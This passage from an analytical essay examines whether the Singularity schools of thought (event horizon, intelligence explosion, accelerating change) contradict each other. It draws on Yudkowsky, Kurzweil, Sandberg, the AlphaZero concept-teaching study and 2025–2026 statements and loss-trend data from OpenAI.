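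Yampolskiy's proof does not concern outcomes, and he accepts that people can usually predict the overall behaviour of an intelligent system without knowing the intermediate steps, just as they can predict ordinary physical processes without following each atom. He cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some of these are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to learn their exact future state is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that even such systems can be predictable on a large scale if the forecaster ignores the small details.

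Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes a completely safe AI impossible, though people can still make AI safer. This conclusion goes further than his proof, because an action can be both unpredictable and harmless. In an example from Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a novice playing a powerful chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. The program is harmless because none of its available moves can hurt anyone.

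Outside a game, nobody has a complete list of the available actions. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both had the same kind of brain. Without such a list, outcomes are harder to predict as well as actions. Everyone knows that a chess game will end in a win, a loss or a draw, but a tenth-century forecaster could not have given a probability to a nuclear war.

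This supports the Event Horizon school better than Deep Blue does, and it doesn't depend on the rule that only an equal can predict a mind. But it doesn't justify "absolutely unpredictable", because some of what we know would still hold. Another passage that Yampolskiy quotes gives the example of chemistry, whose rules are known well enough that even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents.

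### Markets and weather

Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who coined the term "smart contract", objected that unpredictability would not make the Singularity special. If a singularity is a point past which nobody can predict, he wrote, then the stock market is always one, and so is most of the weather. He added that futurists are bad at predicting the future. When a reader answered that people at least know roughly what the world will be like next week, Szabo asked how many people in the 1440s had imagined a society in which most people could read.

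Another reader replied that people predict both markets and weather quite well in broad terms. Share prices tend to rise over the long run, and scientists who disagree about global warming differ by only a few degrees. The reader argued that the Singularity is different because even such broad forecasts fail beyond it. That is a fair answer for the Event Horizon school, but it assumes the strong claim, which is the point in dispute.

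Of Szabo's two examples, share prices are much closer to the Deep Blue argument than the weather is. Weather is hard to forecast because small measurement errors grow quickly, and it isn't directed towards any goal. Share prices are hard to forecast because they already reflect what well-informed traders know, so anyone who could regularly predict their next move could outperform those traders. Investors already make sensible plans for retirement even though few of them can outguess the market.

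### Learning and checking

A lesser mind can study a greater one, so the gap between them need not be fixed the way it is in the Deep Blue argument. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach grandmasters some of AlphaZero's ideas.

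The researchers treated each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. They searched for the sparsest vector, roughly the one with the fewest active components, that met a set of constraints describing the concept. They used both the network and AlphaZero's search through possible continuations to find ideas behind whole sequences of moves. They kept a concept only if another AI that did not know it could learn and use it, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

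They then turned the concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most players would take a pawn or piece with the rook and continue on the kingside, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers compared how well each grandmaster found AlphaZero's moves before and after seeing examples of its play. All four improved, and their comments suggested they understood its plans.

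The test measured whether the grandmasters could find AlphaZero's own moves, which is close to predicting its actions. They got better at this without becoming as strong as AlphaZero. This is evidence against the idea that a lesser mind can make no progress in predicting a greater one until it becomes its equal.

This evidence is limited. The study compared only four players before and after the teaching, so some of the gain may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues had also discarded any concept that they could not teach to another AI, and their method could miss concepts that the network does not represent as a single direction. They chose top grandmasters partly because such players were the most likely to be able to learn. The study therefore shows that some humans can learn some superhuman chess knowledge, but leaves open how much they cannot learn. The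 grandmasters also learned from a fixed network, whereas a mind that kept improving itself might advance further before its students caught up.

People can also check work that they could not have predicted. A mathematician may follow every step of a proof that they would never have thought of, and if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check each step. The Deep Blue argument does not count against this, because someone who can check a proof cannot necessarily find one. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, since people can check a whole proof before they rely on it. They cannot check a plan to reorganize an economy in the same way, and may have to carry it out to learn whether it works.

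## How far the three schools contradict each other

### How the core claims fit together

Yudkowsky held that the three core claims support one another, but he did not say how. The Intelligence Explosion gives acceleration a cause, because if technology can raise the intelligence that produces it, progress can speed itself up in a way it never has before. Accelerating Change gives some support to the word "shortly" in the Event Horizon's core claim. People who expect the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty may put smarter-than-human minds centuries away, and acceleration is a reason to doubt that assumption. The Intelligence Explosion also makes a strange future more likely, since minds that had gone through many rounds of redesign would probably differ from human minds more than the first improved minds would.

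Yet each claim could be true without the others. In 1998, Bostrom described a case in which engineers learn to build things molecule by molecule before anyone builds a superintelligence. He expected progress to be very fast by present standards but saw no singularity in it, because designing complex machines would still be a huge problem. Or if a drug made everyone much cleverer, but only once, and nobody could improve on it, the future might be very odd without any intelligence explosion.

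### Extrapolating Moore's law to 2099

Yudkowsky argues that the strong claims conflict, using the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict 2099. If the Event Horizon's strong claim is true, the attempt is hopeless because the forecaster is trying to predict what a smarter mind will do. If the Intelligence Explosion's strong claim is true, the forecast will greatly underestimate progress, which speeds up once machines do the research.

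Whether forecasting from a curve contradicts the Event Horizon school depends on how far the forecaster extends the curve. Someone who stops at the first smarter-than-human mind can also accept that school's strong claim, and Vinge dated the Singularity in much this way. Extending the curve further conflicts with the strong claim, even if the curve predicts only how much computing power a dollar will buy in 2099 and not what anyone will do with it. The strong claim says the future after the first smarter-than-human mind is "absolutely" unpredictable. Without that word, a believer in the Event Horizon could accept the price forecast.

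The clash with the Intelligence Explosion is about speed. Moore's law describes the work of engineers whose brains never get faster. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, asked what happens when computer-based AIs do the research. The blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity* reprints his answer. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work, AIs that match humans will double their own speed after two years. They can then do two years' work in one, so the next doubling takes a year, and the ones after that take six months, three months and a month and a half. At a steady pace, ten doublings take 20 years. In the loop they take

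2 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/256 = 4 × (1 − 1/1024) ≈ 3.996 years.

The tenth doubling takes about a day and a half, and the total never reaches four years, however many doublings follow.

In the same passage Yudkowsky calculated that computers would match the raw processing power of the human brain in 2021. Doubling every two years from then would multiply speed by about 550 billion by 2099, after 39 doublings. In the loop, AIs would pass that figure by 2025. He got the starting date by projecting a smooth curve, the method of Accelerating Change, and put the explosion after it. The two schools' ideas fit together well enough in this order. The forecast did not match the world of 2025, which counts against the date and against equating raw processing power with intelligence.

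The series also assumes that thinking takes up all the time between doublings. Suppose that six months of the original two-year cycle go into building factories and running tests, and that every later cycle needs the same six months, however fast the thinking gets. Ten doublings then take about eight years. The intervals shrink towards six months, so growth settles into a new exponential, as smooth as the old one but four times as steep, which a forecaster who knew about the bottleneck could extrapolate.

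Yudkowsky knew that faster computers alone do not complete the feedback loop. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he considered what would happen to Moore's law if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that the doubling time might fall from eighteen months to seventeen, because computing power is not what holds the engineers back. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, since developers only have to train a new model, and chip production has the longest, since manufacturers have to build new plants. Software progress could therefore accelerate sharply while chip output followed its earlier trend for some time.

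Sandberg discusses a model in which knowledge X grows as X′ = gX^φ. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential and a forecaster can extend it indefinitely, but if φ is even slightly greater than 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date, which in practice means the model fails some time before then. (If each doubling takes half as long as the last, φ is 2.) Kurzweil's equations avoid this result because he assumes that computing resources grow at a fixed exponential rate, independent of knowledge. Sandberg finds it unclear why knowledge should not speed up their growth, and notes that any such feedback would produce a singularity in finite time. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil said he found it difficult to justify an exponent above 1.

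### What the threshold settles

An intelligence explosion also requires k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers, to be above 1. If k is below 1, the first improvement leads to an average total of 1/(1 − k) improvements, counting itself, so a small increase in k near 1 has a large effect. Raising k from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the total from 10 to 100.

Passing the threshold has much less effect on the speed. If k is 1.01 and each round of improvement takes a month, the number of improvements per round doubles about every 70 months, which is slower than Moore's law. As long as k and the length of a round stay the same, growth follows the kind of smooth exponential that Kurzweil likes to extrapolate. Passing the threshold is therefore compatible with Accelerating Change, even in its strong form. Yudkowsky gets his contradiction from a separate part of the claim,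 that progress will move to the timescale of transistors, making the rounds much shorter.

Whether k would be above 1 is an unsettled factual question. Hanson argued in 1998 that people make the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder as people become more capable. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law. Chess programs show a similar pattern, according to a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Their ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithm performance grew exponentially.

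That looks like a poor return on so much improvement partly because of the choice of scale. An extra 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Forethought adds that a loop too weak to run away alone might still do so when combined with the others. Yudkowsky later wrote a long paper on the returns to reinvested intelligence, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and called the subject "an open problem" in the title of its last chapter.

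### The explosion as a forecast

Yudkowsky's example leaves out the most direct conflict, which is between the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. Adherents of the Intelligence Explosion expect smarter-than-human minds to improve themselves quickly and become superintelligent before they run into physical limits. All of this would happen in the period that the Event Horizon school, in its strong form, calls absolutely unpredictable. If that were right, nobody could rule out that the first such mind would decline to build a successor, or would spend a century on something unrelated. Kurzweil can avoid the problem by ending his curve before that period, but Good and Yudkowsky cannot, because their thesis is about what happens during it.

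People still often combine the intelligence explosion with the event horizon, arguing that the explosion is why the future is unpredictable. Vinge came close to this in 1993. It is a sensible argument for limited unpredictability, but anyone who makes it has already predicted the explosion.

The Event Horizon school has the same difficulty with its own core claim. That the future will be "weirder by far than most science fiction" is a prediction, because it can turn out false. Superintelligent minds might, for example, leave human life alone and keep the Earth as a quiet park. Someone who could not predict anything would have no more reason to expect a bizarre future than this one. A defender might reply that most possible futures would look weird to people today, but that is an estimate of how likely different futures are, which no one could make if the strong claim were true.

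OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recalls that when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, many at the company found it "a little strange how much daily life just kept going". This suggests that people are apt to expect too much strangeness from a milestone. It does not refute the core claim, which concerns minds that surpass the best human ones, because a program can hold a good conversation without being such a mind.

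### Versions that can all be true

The contradictions disappear if each school weakens its claims slightly. Adherents of Accelerating Change can keep their curves for broad measures, such as the price of computing, and accept that the slope may change when machines take over research. Adherents of the Intelligence Explosion can allow for bottlenecks. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers an intelligence explosion very likely and still expects a slow takeoff. Adherents of the Event Horizon can say that particular inventions and ways of life will be hard to foresee, rather than "absolutely" unpredictable.

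Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* already combines the ideas in roughly this way. He compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole and grants that it is hard to see beyond. But physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without visiting one, and he thinks people can similarly reason about life after the Singularity. He treats Vinge's problem as a warning about the limits of imagination but still makes forecasts, predicting that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. In his account, history only seems to break at the Singularity, because growth stays finite and continuous.

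Bostrom's 1998 division produces less conflict than Yudkowsky's. His three ideas were Verticality (extremely fast progress), Superintelligence and Unpredictability, and he thought Vinge believed all three. Verticality does not require a smooth curve, and Superintelligence does not require a feedback loop, so two of Yudkowsky's three clashes cannot arise. Bostrom asked what we should say if Verticality and Superintelligence came true but people could still predict what followed: that there had been no Singularity, or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. He considered this a purely verbal question, but one worth clearing up.

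Sandberg divides the subject more finely, into nine meanings. He separates technology that speeds up the development of better technology from minds that improve themselves, and both from the mere arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky puts the first in Accelerating Change and the other two in the Intelligence Explosion. Sandberg notes that such things would probably, but not necessarily, happen together, which is why writers confuse them. He also defines the prediction horizon more mildly than Yudkowsky does, as a future that people cannot predict "from our current limited knowledge and experience" but might be able to predict after learning more.

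One model in his survey gives a formula for how far ahead the horizon is. Hamacher studied markets in which prices and quantities keep adjusting to each other, and found that small errors about the present can grow exponentially. If an error grows in proportion to e^(λt), a forecaster who starts with an error of δ and can tolerate one of Δ can predict for a time of ln(Δ/δ)/λ. This time gets shorter as λ rises, and each tenfold gain in the accuracy of the starting data lengthens it by the same amount. Long-run averages can still be predictable beyond the horizon.

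### Altman's event horizon

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the language of all three schools in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but went on to forecast systems that could work out novel insights in 2026, robots that might do real-world tasks in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He described progress as "one smooth curve" and AI's help with AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

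He seems to have used "event horizon" to mean a point of no return, since his forecasts would make no sense if he meant what the Event Horizon school means, a point beyond which the future can't be predicted. The year's results in mathematics showed that his forecast for 2026 was right. He did expect that he would eventually be unable to predict what came next, and wrote that it was hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035.

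By December 2026 Altman expected foresight to run out much sooner. On a podcast released on the 6th, he said that people in 2000 could predict 2020 quite accurately and that people in 2020 could predict 2025 roughly, but that he could not say with any confidence what would happen in 2029. The remark appears in a Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026). On this account the range of foresight has fallen from twenty years to five, and then to less than three. The earlier figures are generous, since Altman's own 2025 essay had suggested that a 2020 forecast of something close to human-level AI by 2025 would have sounded wild.

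On the same podcast he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). He thought the order of inventions was probably "very unpredictable, but the trend seems certain". This view clearly expresses the compatible versions of the schools, because he forecasts the trend but not the details.

Altman also wants to keep the future predictable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, a week earlier, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called on AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. In *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Sanders (2026) quotes Altman explaining on the podcast that with a limit on AI's intelligence relative to people's, "we can still understand and make good predictions about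 the future". He did not think the limit had to be a "forever limit", because he expected people to get smarter too.

The proposal assumes that prediction gets gradually worse as the gap widens. Under the strong Event Horizon claim, a small gap would be no better than a large one, because anyone below the AI's level would be equally unable to predict what it does. In chess, by contrast, a wider gap makes the winner easier to predict, but chess players know in advance what moves are possible. Altman's concern is that nobody will know what much smarter models can do, and in that situation a narrower gap probably would help.

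### The pace of progress in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence that bears on whether progress follows smooth curves or accelerates itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text, measured by log-perplexity, and proposes that developers adopt this measure as a common standard. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

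*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years on the old line and less than five months on the new one. Extrapolating the old line in January 2026 would therefore have misdated this threshold by more than two years, whereas the strong form of Accelerating Change holds that such thresholds can be dated in advance.

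The bend does not prove that a feedback loop has begun. AI does a growing share of the research at OpenAI. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. But the line had already bent by then, so the agents' later gains cannot have started the bend. The same article cites METR's estimate that the abilities of Anthropic's models are growing at 1.9 times the historical rate, with other explanations still open. Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

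Forecasters disagree about what comes next, though less than one might expect. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. For that year, Erdil predicts AIs that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040.

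Sandberg warned that historical growth data can probably neither support nor refute the explosion and horizon models, because past trends in technology may not show what smarter minds would do. OpenAI's figures are more relevant, since they concern the machines that might begin to improve themselves, but they cover only thirteen models. A single large advance in training methods could also have made the trend steeper. In that case the slope should fall back towards its earlier value over the next few models, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should make it steeper still.
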